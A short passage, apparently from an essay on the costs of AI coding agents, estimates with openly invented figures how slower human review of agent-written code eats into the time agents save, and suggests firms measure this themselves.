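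All of this uses up some of the time that agents save. In the worked example of the settlement program, slowing checking by a factor of eight cut the expected saving from 59.5 hours to 21.4. If lost knowledge slowed reviewers that much, keeping the knowledge would be worth up to 38 hours of the company's time per job of that size. Those figures are invented, but a firm could find its own by comparing how long its engineers take to check similar changes in code they know well and in code that only an agent has worked on.
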